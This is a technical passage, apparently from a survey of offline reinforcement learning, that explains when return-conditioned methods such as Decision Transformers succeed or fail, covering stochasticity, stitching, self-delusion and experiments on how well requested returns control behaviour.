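The user could avoid the problem above by asking for 5, but this requires knowing which returns luck produced. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a request for a return can be trusted. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so no return exceeds $H$. Let $f(s)$ be the target that the program enters in state $s$. Their theorem has three conditions:

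- In every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves exactly the requested return with a probability of at least $\alpha_f$.
- After any action in any state, the reward and the next state differ from fixed, predictable values with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state itself may be random.
- The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, so that $f(s) = f(s') + r$, where $s'$ is the next state. A Decision Transformer does this already.

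If $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return of the resulting policy and $s_1$ is the starting state, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0, repeating the actions from any recorded episode, from the same start, produces the same return. When $\varepsilon$ is above 0, some of the episodes that achieved a given return were lucky. Luck can account for a larger share of these episodes when the return is rarer, which is why the bound contains $1/\alpha_f$. For episodes of 10 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha_f = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only 1% of episodes achieved the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2, which gives no guarantee because it is more than the maximum possible return.

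The theorem compares the achieved return with the requested one, so it is little help in judging whether the requested return was high enough. To get the best policy, the user must also know the highest achievable return and ask for it. If the environment is fully deterministic and that return occurs in the data from every starting state, the resulting policy is exactly optimal.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use small examples to show that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. One has the same structure as the choice between the safe and risky options, and a better target return solves it. In another, no target return works well. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. The bad action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1, and the behaviour policy takes it 90% of the time. In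 100 episodes, each action produces a return of 1 about 9 times, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses between them with equal probability. It averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for 0 gives an even lower average.

### When good episodes are rare

Even in a deterministic environment, the requested return may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one where the first action leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, the right action earns 1 point, but the behaviour policy takes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, the right action earns half a point, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. The chance of collecting $k$ points is therefore proportional to $0.1^k$ in the better branch and $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$ in the worse one.

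Asking for 1 point makes the worse branch 2.5 times as likely as the better one, and asking for 5 points makes it almost 100 times as likely. Only a request for more than $H/2$ points, which the worse branch can't yield, leads to the better one. With 20 steps, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion scores that high.

Methods based on dynamic programming do not have this problem. They estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state, so they can learn from single steps. The data must contain each useful step, but the steps can come from different episodes.

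With limited data, the network will also predict imperfectly. Let $L$ be the average KL divergence between the correct action probabilities and the learned ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that imperfect learning costs at most a further

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

where $C_f$ limits how much more often the ideal return-conditioned policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. Here, the requested return must have a probability of at least $\alpha_f$ in every state, not just at the start. A small training loss is therefore little comfort if the requested return is rare. The researchers derive a similar bound for behaviour cloning on the best-scoring episodes. The main difference is that cloning discards the other episodes, while a return-conditioned network can learn from them how the environment is usually navigated.

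They tested the effect of rare returns by simulating a point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The data for each test were 100 episodes of 400 steps, in which the point wandered at random with a drift towards the top right. They changed only the reward between tests.

- With a dense reward, which decreases gradually with distance from the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as IQL, a dynamic-programming method.
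- With a sparse reward, which is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, they struggled.
- With a "ring of fire" of negative reward around the goal, they never achieved a positive return. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than inside it, so the data contained few positive returns, if any.

These failures occurred in a deterministic environment, so luck in the environment can't explain them.

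### Stitching

Stitching, which means combining good parts of different episodes, is hard for return-conditioned policies for a related reason. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an abstract example, retold here with delivery robots. Some robots start at a depot. Half of them go to a bridge and turn back, and none of the robots from the depot scores anything. Other robots start at a mill, cross the same bridge and score 1. A new robot that starts at the depot should go to the bridge and cross it. The recordings contain both steps, but in different episodes.

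No recorded robot that started at the depot ever scored, so a request for 1 point there has no matching example. If the user asks for 0, the robot goes to the bridge half the time, but the target is still 0 when it arrives, so it turns back as the recorded robots from the depot did. To score, the user would have to ask for 0 at the depot and then switch to 1 at the bridge, which breaks the rule of subtracting rewards received from the target and still works only half the time. Even this fails with a Decision Transformer, because its input includes the start at the depot, and every recorded robot with that history turned back. Dynamic programming would assign a value of 1 to standing at the bridge and carry that value back to the depot.

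A real network might do better than this analysis suggests, because it also responds to requests that never occurred in the data. The researchers tested this by adding a wall to the point environment and recording separate episodes for the two halves of the route. RvS, a return-conditioned policy that uses an ordinary network with only the current state and target return as inputs, did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added episodes that left the starting area in the wrong direction, RvS did no better than cloning the best episodes. They conclude that RvS had followed the most common behaviour until it reached a state where the target return was informative.

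In Chen and colleagues' shortest-path demonstration, the Decision Transformer joined pieces of different random walks, so stitching is possible. Those walks left each point in many directions, which probably made good continuations depend less on where a walk had started.

The same strengths and weaknesses appeared in D4RL, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two return-conditioned methods with two cloning methods and two based on dynamic programming. The dynamic-programming methods did best on most datasets, and their lead was especially large in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze and the recorded behaviour is highly random. The Decision Transformer did best on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. These demonstrations were good but not optimal, and they covered few states, which made one of the dynamic-programming methods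 very unstable. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the dynamic-programming methods' performance recovered. Return-conditioning can therefore be a good practical choice when the recorded behaviour is already good and the environment is predictable.

### Removing luck from the labels

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that the usual test tasks hide the problem of chance. Robot simulations and Atari games are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so replaying a successful sequence of actions mostly works in them. It would work much less well in a conversation or in traffic.

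They illustrate the problem with a gambling task that has three actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The third also loses on average, and never pays exactly 1. Among episodes with a return of 1, the policy took the first action in two thirds and the second in one third. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore averages $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$, even though it could get 1 every time by always taking the first action.

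Paster and colleagues then ask which labels a supervised policy can reliably deliver. Let $I(\tau)$ be any label computed from an episode $\tau$, such as its return or its final state. They prove that the policy can achieve a label $z$ every time if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z).$$

In words, knowing the label must not change the odds of what the environment does next. In the safe-or-risky example, the label "return of 10" fails this test if the payout counts as part of the next state, because the gamble pays out in 10% of all risky episodes but in every risky episode with that label. The label "took the risky option" passes because the gamble still pays out in 10% of those episodes.

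Their method, ESPER, learns such labels automatically in three phases. In the first, a network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters while a second network tries to predict the next state with the cluster as a clue. The clustering network minimises

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau)),$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the weights of the two terms. The first term favours clusters that reveal which actions the episode contains, and the second penalises clusters that help to predict the environment. Next, another network estimates the average return of each cluster. Finally, a policy trains with these averages as labels, much as Schmidhuber had suggested for outcomes that depend on chance. In the safe-or-risky example, ideal clusters would give every risky episode the label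 1 and every safe one the label 5, so a request for the highest label would lead to the safe option.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded episodes come from a player that only stacks pieces in that column. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player scores 1 for making a 128 tile. The table shows each method's best average return, and the maximum is 1 in every task.

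| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's results table lists 0.80, but according to the text the return-conditioned policy could not exceed 0.2. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The other two tasks show the expected weakness more clearly. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy, as the theory predicts for an error not caused by a lack of data.

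ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, which may be hard to learn. Training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and performance depends on which clusters form. The researchers also tuned the number of clusters and the weight $\beta_{\text{act}}$ separately for each environment. Each run took only about an hour. On deterministic robot tasks, where there is little luck to remove, ESPER performed about as well as the Decision Transformer.

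### Separating actions from chance

Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER does not allow for random rewards and still reduces each cluster to a single number, its average return. Two very different behaviours with the same average return therefore get the same label, and the policy may mix them.

Paster and colleagues also found an error in the original proof, which claimed that the guarantee holds for policies without memory. Their counterexample has two choices in a row, each 0 or 1. One cluster contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. In the first cluster, each choice is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so a policy without memory picks the second choice at random and produces a sequence from the wrong cluster half the time. They corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory of the whole episode, but report that policies without memory work well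 in practice.

Dichotomy of Control, the method of Yang and colleagues, replaces the return with a learned code $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the future of an episode. The policy learns to predict actions from the code, under the constraints

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

Here $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is the episode so far, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The code may therefore contain information about future actions, but once the current action is known, it must not add information about the reward or the next state. In the safe-or-risky example, it could distinguish risky episodes from safe ones but not lucky gambles from unlucky ones.

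The program chooses the code for the user, because the code's numbers have no obvious meaning. It draws many candidate codes, estimates the average return of each with a value function, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the average return the policy achieves equals this estimate if the constraints hold exactly, the data match the real environment and the networks learn perfectly.

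Their first test was the example with no good target, in which the behaviour policy rarely takes the better action. Plain return-conditioning chose at random, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. They also used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent often slips sideways, and made the recordings worse by replacing a share of a trained program's actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead at every level of slipperiness, and with 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behaviour cloning. On simulated robots with added noise, the gains were largest in harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

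The resulting system is much more complicated because, besides the policy, it has to learn the code, a way of proposing codes, a value function, and a network that measures violations of the constraints. In practice it penalises violations instead of ruling them out, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The value function also reintroduces return prediction, and the program now seeks a high return through its search over codes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching either.

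### Training on the model's own episodes

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains repeatedly on new episodes that it collects. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, show that repeated training can introduce these errors instead of correcting them. They study commands to reach a goal in a certain number of steps. The goal can be a certain return if the state includes a running total of the reward.

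Each round of training applies the conditioning formula to the episodes of the previous round. In simplified notation, the policy after round $n+1$ is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, h, g) \propto \bar{\pi}_n(a \mid s, h)\, \bar{Q}_n(g \mid s, h, a),$$

where $h$ is the number of steps, $\bar{Q}_n$ is the chance of ending at goal $g$ after action $a$, and $\bar{\pi}_n$ is the previous policy averaged over all the commands it received. Because of this averaging, hindsight labelling loses track of which command the agent was following when it acted.

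Their example has a single decision and two possible end states, A and B. One action leads to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to B, and the other action does the reverse. The requested state is A half the time and B half the time. The best policy always takes the action more likely to reach the requested state, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose training starts from this best policy. Half of all episodes end in A. In 60% of those, the agent took the action that favours A. In the other 40%, it was aiming for B and missed, but hindsight labelling turns these misses into examples of how to reach A. When asked for A, the next policy therefore takes the action that favours A only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. In this example, the success rate stays at that poor level in further rounds, despite the word "diverge" in the paper's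 title, because the policy's average over both commands doesn't change.

Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that training cannot converge to the best policy if two goals require different actions at the last step and every action has some probability of reaching either goal. Schmidhuber had recommended this training procedure only for deterministic environments, but researchers later tested practical versions in stochastic ones.

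The damage is small if chance plays only a small part. In the same example, with an action that works 90% of the time, the success rate falls to 82%, and with one that works 99% of the time, it falls to 98%. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves more generally that the learned policies and their success rates are continuous at deterministic environments, both after a limited number of rounds and in the long run. This means that a sufficiently small amount of randomness changes them only slightly. The paper also gives the first explicit estimates of the size of the change, and its analysis covers Online Decision Transformers.

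### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

The recordings may also come from someone who knew more than the model does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's episodes correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

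Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. In the recordings, the prize was always in the box that the expert opened, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The model has treated its own random choice as evidence about the location of the prize, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

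The mistake lies in treating an action as an observation. They distinguish the two with the notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that someone set the action from outside, without the expert's knowledge:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model can learn what an expert knew by observing the expert's action, but when the model itself acts, it can learn only from what happens afterwards.

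The error can also persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where one arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own past pulls as evidence kept repeating its earlier choices, and in two of the runs it settled on a wrong arm. A model that used only the payouts as evidence tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. The simulation is small, but the cause of the error is clear from the mathematics.

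A Decision Transformer's input includes past actions, which Chen and colleagues suggested help the model identify which policy produced an episode. During use, however, the model chose those actions itself, so an early blunder might lead it to continue as a weak player would.

Ortega and colleagues argue that a target return causes the same kind of delusion. A user's target is also a choice made from outside, but the model treats it as a fact about how the episode will turn out. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose that whether the gamble will pay has already been decided but is hidden. Conditioning on a return of 10 raises the probability that it will pay from 10% to 100%, so the model acts as if the gamble were certain to pay.

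Text has the same problem, because people write with knowledge and intentions that the text doesn't fully reveal. If a language model invents a statement, it may then treat the statement as if an informed person had written it. In the paper's opening example, an imagined fast-food assistant claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to that claim after the customer corrects it.

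The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. The loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action, but the model's own action goes into its history. The model then learns to imitate the expert without treating its own actions as the expert's. The expert must be available throughout training. With a fixed set of recordings, the model may choose an action the expert did not take, and the recording can't show what would have followed. Switching to another episode that contains the action does not help, since the hidden facts may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues leave this as an open problem, although they expect the delusion to matter little when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

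## Experiments with return labels: does the requested return control behaviour?

Even an ideal return-conditioned model can miss its target when chance affects the outcome. A real network may also miss because it has learned to use the target very little. To test for this, researchers run the same trained model many times, changing only the target return, and compare the returns it achieves with those they requested. Most of these experiments use simulated robots and Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, so chance is unlikely to explain the misses.

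### Early measurements

Chen and colleagues compared requested and achieved returns in the original Decision Transformer paper. The two were highly correlated in every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker (a two-legged walking robot). In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model could exceed the best episode in its training data when the target was high enough, but its score was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100.

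A high correlation between requested and achieved return is a weaker result than a match. A model that always delivers half the requested return has a perfect correlation, and a correlation over a wide range can hide stretches where the request makes no difference. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) reports such stretches for a network trained on Walker recordings, half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert. Requesting a score of 100 produced 70, and requesting 110 produced 105. Over the whole range of targets, the achieved scores clustered at the levels of the two recorded policies.

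This is not necessarily a fault in the network. If no recorded episode scored 85, the data don't show how to score 85, and imitating one of the two policies is reasonable. But the user can then only switch between the two policies and can't adjust the return gradually.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found a different error in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They tracked the return-to-go that the program feeds to the model, which should reach 0 at the end of an episode if the robot collects exactly the requested reward. With a Decision Transformer, it ended far below 0 for every target they tried, so the robot had collected much more reward than requested. Overshooting is harmless if the user wants the highest possible score, but it is a failure in one of the paper's proposed applications, where a game developer wants a single model to play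 at the level of beginners as well as experts.

### A sweep from random to expert level

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) measures the response in more detail. For Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the researchers raised the target in steps of 100 points, from the return of a random policy to that of an expert. This gave at least 32 targets per robot, and they ran 30 episodes for each. They then converted all returns to the D4RL scale, where random play scores 0 and an expert 100, and computed the root-mean-square error

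$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{score}_{\text{real},j} - \text{score}_{\text{tgt},j}\big)^2}$$

over the $n$ targets. An error of 10 means that the model typically missed the requested score by about 10 points, with large misses counting extra.

Each robot has three sets of recordings. "Medium" data come from one policy that earns roughly a third of an expert's score. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while a policy was learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert episodes. The table shows the errors of the Decision Transformer and three later variants. RADT is the redesigned network of Tanaka and colleagues, QT also trains the model to favour actions with high estimated value according to a value function, and Q-Align DT is the new paper's method.

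| Recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Walker, medium | 30.7 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 6.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.1 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
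| Hopper, medium-expert | 16.9 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |

A model that scored 50 whatever the user requested would have an error of about 29. On the HalfCheetah medium data, the Decision Transformer has an error of 29.2, and Decision ConvFormer, a variant that uses local filters instead of attention, has an error of 28.9. The researchers report that many models behaved almost the same on HalfCheetah at every target.

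Part of this error was unavoidable, however. The researchers used the same range of targets for all three of a robot's datasets, so on medium data many targets were probably higher than any recorded return. The Decision Transformer's usual score on HalfCheetah medium data is about 43. A model that hit every target up to 43 exactly, and scored 43 on all higher targets, would still have an error of about 25. On this dataset, the measure therefore hardly distinguishes good control within the recorded range from no control.

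This may also explain why Chen and colleagues saw an almost perfect match in HalfCheetah. They used medium-replay data, for which the later paper reports an error of 30.9. Perfect control up to a score of 37 and no control above it would give an error of about 29, while no control at all would give about 32.

The medium-expert data allow a fairer test because they include expert episodes. A Decision Transformer trained on these data reaches about 87 on HalfCheetah, so perfect control up to that score would leave an error of about 3, but the actual error was 19.8. A model that only switched between the medium and expert policies, which score about 43 and 90, would have an error of about 19. The result therefore fits the two-level response that Emmons and colleagues saw in Walker.

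QT is better than the Decision Transformer at maximising reward but worse at following the requested return. With high targets, it averages 90 on the nine datasets, against 76 for the Decision Transformer. But its average error in the sweep is 34.2, against 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, and a model that always scored 50 would have a smaller error than QT. QT's value function favours high-return actions even when the user requests a low return.

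### Where the return gets lost inside the network

Tanaka and colleagues looked inside a Decision Transformer for the cause. In a transformer, each attention layer updates the vector at every position with a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$, called attention scores, add up to 1, so more weight on the states leaves less for the returns. The researchers trained the model on Ant medium-replay data and examined the first attention layer at the state token from which the model predicts the next action. Most of the weight fell on state tokens and very little on returns-to-go. The researchers concluded that much of the information about the target return is probably lost in this layer.

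Attention scores by themselves are weak evidence. A token with a small attention weight can still change the output if its value vector is large, and later layers may use information that the first layer did not. The finding is plausible, though, because recent states and actions often show which policy produced an episode, and therefore what that policy will do next. The return-to-go then improves the prediction only a little, so training does little to make the network use it.

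Changing the network gives stronger evidence. RADT processes the returns-to-go separately from the states and actions and then combines the two in two ways. One module has attention scores that cover only the returns, so the states cannot crowd them out. The other uses the return-to-go of each step to rescale the state vector $s$ (and likewise the action vector):

$$s^{\sharp} = (1+\gamma) \otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s) + \beta.$$

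Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are lists of numbers that a small network computes from the return-to-go, $\otimes$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and LayerNorm puts the state vector on a standard scale. Srivastava and colleagues also used multiplication to make their 2019 networks follow commands.

Tanaka and colleagues report that RADT reduced the absolute difference between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on robot tasks and 34.4% in Atari. Each module also helped when used alone. The improvement was smaller when the Q-Align DT researchers retrained RADT for their sweep. RADT's error was lower than the Decision Transformer's on eight of the nine datasets but much higher on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Tanaka and colleagues had tested only seven targets per dataset, so the choice of targets may account for part of the difference between the two studies' results.

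In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the return input mainly for efficiency. Return tokens take up a third of a Decision Transformer's sequence, although each represents a single number, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. SlimDT, their network, removes these tokens, which reduces that computation to about four ninths of the original. It merges the return with the states either before or after the transformer processes the sequence. When the merge comes after, the transformer processes all past states and actions without information about the target return, which only adjusts the result at the end.

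This late adjustment worked best on the simulated walkers and runners. SlimDT averaged 82.6 on the nine datasets, versus 76.2 for the original design. The score rose from 67.6 to 99.4 on Hopper medium data, but only from 42.6 to 43.0 on HalfCheetah medium data.

On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, performance depended heavily on how the model received the return. Placing the raw number beside the state failed. When the researchers converted the return into a list of 64 numbers before giving it to the model, the average score was 45.6, compared with 32.2 for the Decision Transformer. Their best single design averaged 48.3. The headline figure of 53.1 comes from picking the best of eight designs separately for each task.

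These scores do not measure how well the requested return controls behaviour, because the researchers used only one high target per task. In Hopper the target was 7,200, more than twice the expert return of about 3,234. A sequence of returns-to-go also contains information about past rewards. If the return-to-go drops from 10 to 7, the last action earned 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that this information helps on Adroit, where rewards jump at important moments that the state may not clearly show. The return input can therefore improve a model's performance even if the requested return has little influence. Varying the initial target separates the two effects, because a higher target raises every return-to-go by the same amount without changing the differences between them.

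### Adding a critic

Q-Align DT tries to fix the weak response through training. Besides the usual imitation loss, it has a rule that a higher requested return must not lead to an action with a lower estimated value. The estimates come from a critic, a value function $Q(s,a)$ trained alongside the policy.

During training, the program adds a random number $\delta$ to every return-to-go in the input. The model then proposes two actions for the same state, $\hat{a}$ for the original request and $\hat{a}^{\delta}$ for the altered one. Suppose the critic values the action for a request of 500 at 400 and the action for a request of 700 at 380. The order is wrong, so the program adds the difference of 20 to the loss. If the second action had a value of 401, there would be no penalty, even though the request was 200 points higher. With $L_{\text{SL}}$ for the imitation loss and $\lambda$ for the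 weight of the rule, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SL}} + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{wrong order}]\,\big|Q(s_i,\hat{a}_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i,\hat{a}_i)\big|.$$

The rule corrects only the order, and the imitation loss determines the size of the response. When the researchers also rewarded larger differences between correctly ordered actions, the model's score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper medium data and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker.

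A critic that learns only from recorded actions mostly estimates how well the behaviour policy would do. Q-Align DT instead estimates the value of the next state from the action that its own policy would choose if the user requested a higher return. Freezing the critic after its initial training raised the average error on the medium datasets from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot collapsed within the first few steps and scored almost nothing. A low target can be hard to hit because there are many ways to do badly, and a robot that falls over at once earns far less than one that walks slowly.

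The full Q-Align DT had an average error of 9.0 and the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah medium data, its best score was about 65, and perfect control up to that score would still give an error of about 12, close to its actual error of 12.4. Adding only the ordering rule to a Decision Transformer reduced the average error from 21.4 to 12.8, while adding only Q-Align DT's small extra layer, which blends neighbouring steps, reduced it to 19.3.

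The requested return also visibly changed how the robots moved. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and higher targets made it run faster. The researchers used this to control its speed in a different task, where the robot has to run at a given speed and loses points for deviating from it. They searched for the best target return at the lowest and highest speeds, trying 40 candidates around a base value, and interpolated for the speeds in between. Q-Align DT achieved an average return of −142, against −765 for a Decision Transformer treated in the same way. MACAW and PEARL, two methods trained on the speed task itself, achieved −122 and −274.

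The researchers call this zero-shot transfer, meaning transfer without training on the new task, although the search required trial runs. With only 5 candidates, the return was still −159. At the higher speeds of 4 to 10, Q-Align DT had the best average return, but not the best return at every speed. At speed 7, for instance, RADT achieved −1,026 and Q-Align DT −1,442.

The method also brings the model closer to maximising reward. If the requested return exceeds every recorded return, the imitation loss has no matching examples. The researchers prove that the ordering rule then leads to the action with the highest value according to the critic, provided the data cover every action. On HalfCheetah medium data, the model scored 42.8 without the rule, about the same as an ordinary Decision Transformer, and 61.7 with $\lambda = 1$. The improvement depends on a value function, which the Decision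 Transformer was designed to avoid using.

How well the requested return controls behaviour also depends on the critic's quality. In Hopper, the critic's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with actual returns, so they put actions in nearly the right order. In one version of AntMaze, where rewards are rare, the correlation was only 0.26.

### Comparison with imitating the best episodes

Like Chen and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues compared return conditioning with cloning the best episodes, but they tuned the cloning more carefully. They also trained a version of RvS that takes a goal instead of a return, such as a location in the maze or a kitchen with every task complete.

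| Tasks | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best episodes | Decision Transformer | RvS, return | RvS, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.7 | – |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | 51.5 | 36.7 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The first row resembles the earlier result. The equal scores suggest that a high target selects the same behaviour as discarding the weaker episodes would. If the model ignored the return input, it would score about as well as cloning on all the data, which is much lower in this row. A single high target can't show whether the model has learned anything finer than the difference between good and bad episodes. Only a range of targets can show that, and Emmons and colleagues found just two levels in Walker.

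The average also hides cases where the return input contributed nothing. On HalfCheetah medium-replay data, Chen and colleagues reported scores of 36.6 for the Decision Transformer and 4.3 for behaviour cloning on all the data. With better tuning, Emmons and colleagues also got 36.6 from cloning.

In AntMaze, conditioning on a target return worked much less well than cloning the successful episodes, but conditioning on a goal worked better than either. Emmons and colleagues speculate that the goal's location helps the network generalise across space. The comparison somewhat favours goals, since choosing a suitable one requires knowing how the reward is defined.

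Researchers who use a target return don't need trial runs to decide how many episodes to keep, but they may need them to choose the target. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task and left choosing it without trial runs as an open problem.

Neither of the two 2026 papers compares its method with cloning the best episodes. On the nine datasets they share with Emmons and colleagues, such cloning averaged 74.0 in the earlier study, while SlimDT averaged 82.6 and Q-Align DT averaged 95.2. This suggests that the newer methods outperform cloning the best episodes, but the return input may not be the reason, because SlimDT also uses a different network and Q-Align DT uses a critic. Training SlimDT's network on only the best episodes, with no return input, would show how much of its lead comes from the requested return.

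### Letting the model choose its target

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had the model predict a target return instead of choosing one themselves. They trained a single network on 41 Atari games, where a good return in one game may be a poor one in another. The data were 4.1 billion steps from programs that were learning the games, so the play ranged from beginner to expert.

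The network learns to predict the return-to-go from the recent screens, then the action from the screens and that return, and then the reward. If the program simply drew a return from the network's prediction, the model would play like a typical episode in the data. Lee and colleagues therefore shift the prediction towards high returns:

$$P^*(R_t) \propto P_\theta(R_t \mid \text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R_t - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

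$R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns, and $\kappa$, set to 10, controls the strength of the shift. The formula favours returns that are high but plausible. Suppose the limits are −20 and 100, and the network predicts returns of 20, 50 and 80 with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. After the shift, the probabilities are about 12%, 62% and 26%. If the network had given 80 a probability of only 0.01%, the program would still almost never choose it.

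The program samples a new target return at every step, then an action to match it. If the player has just lost a life, high returns become less likely, so the target tends to fall. A target the user sets at the start does not adjust to mistakes in this way.

Kumar and colleagues had used a similar exponential weight in 2019 to favour high returns. Lee and colleagues derive theirs from a technique for guiding text generation and treat it as the probability that an expert is playing. Their formula defines an "expert" as anyone likely to collect a high return, so a lucky episode counts as much as a skilful one.

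The model reached 126% of human-level performance, compared with 101% for the training data. These figures are averages over the middle half of the games, which limits the influence of extreme scores. Programs trained on a single game still did better. The researchers had the resources for only one training run. The model's performance rose steadily as its size increased from 10 million to 200 million weights, while a version trained by plain imitation improved much more slowly or levelled off.

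In one sense, Lee and colleagues' model does infer a return, because nobody enters one during play and the network has to estimate from the last few screens what it can still achieve. But it learned to do this from data labelled with the correct return at every step, so it did not have to work out what counts as success in each game. Its preference for high returns comes from the exponential factor. Without that factor, the same network would use the same estimates to reproduce average play. A network that inferred an unstated reward would have to recognise good play in a game whose rewards it had never received. Lee and colleagues held out five games to test transfer, but they trained the model further on recordings of those games before testing it.

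## Experiments without return labels: skill inference in chess and code models

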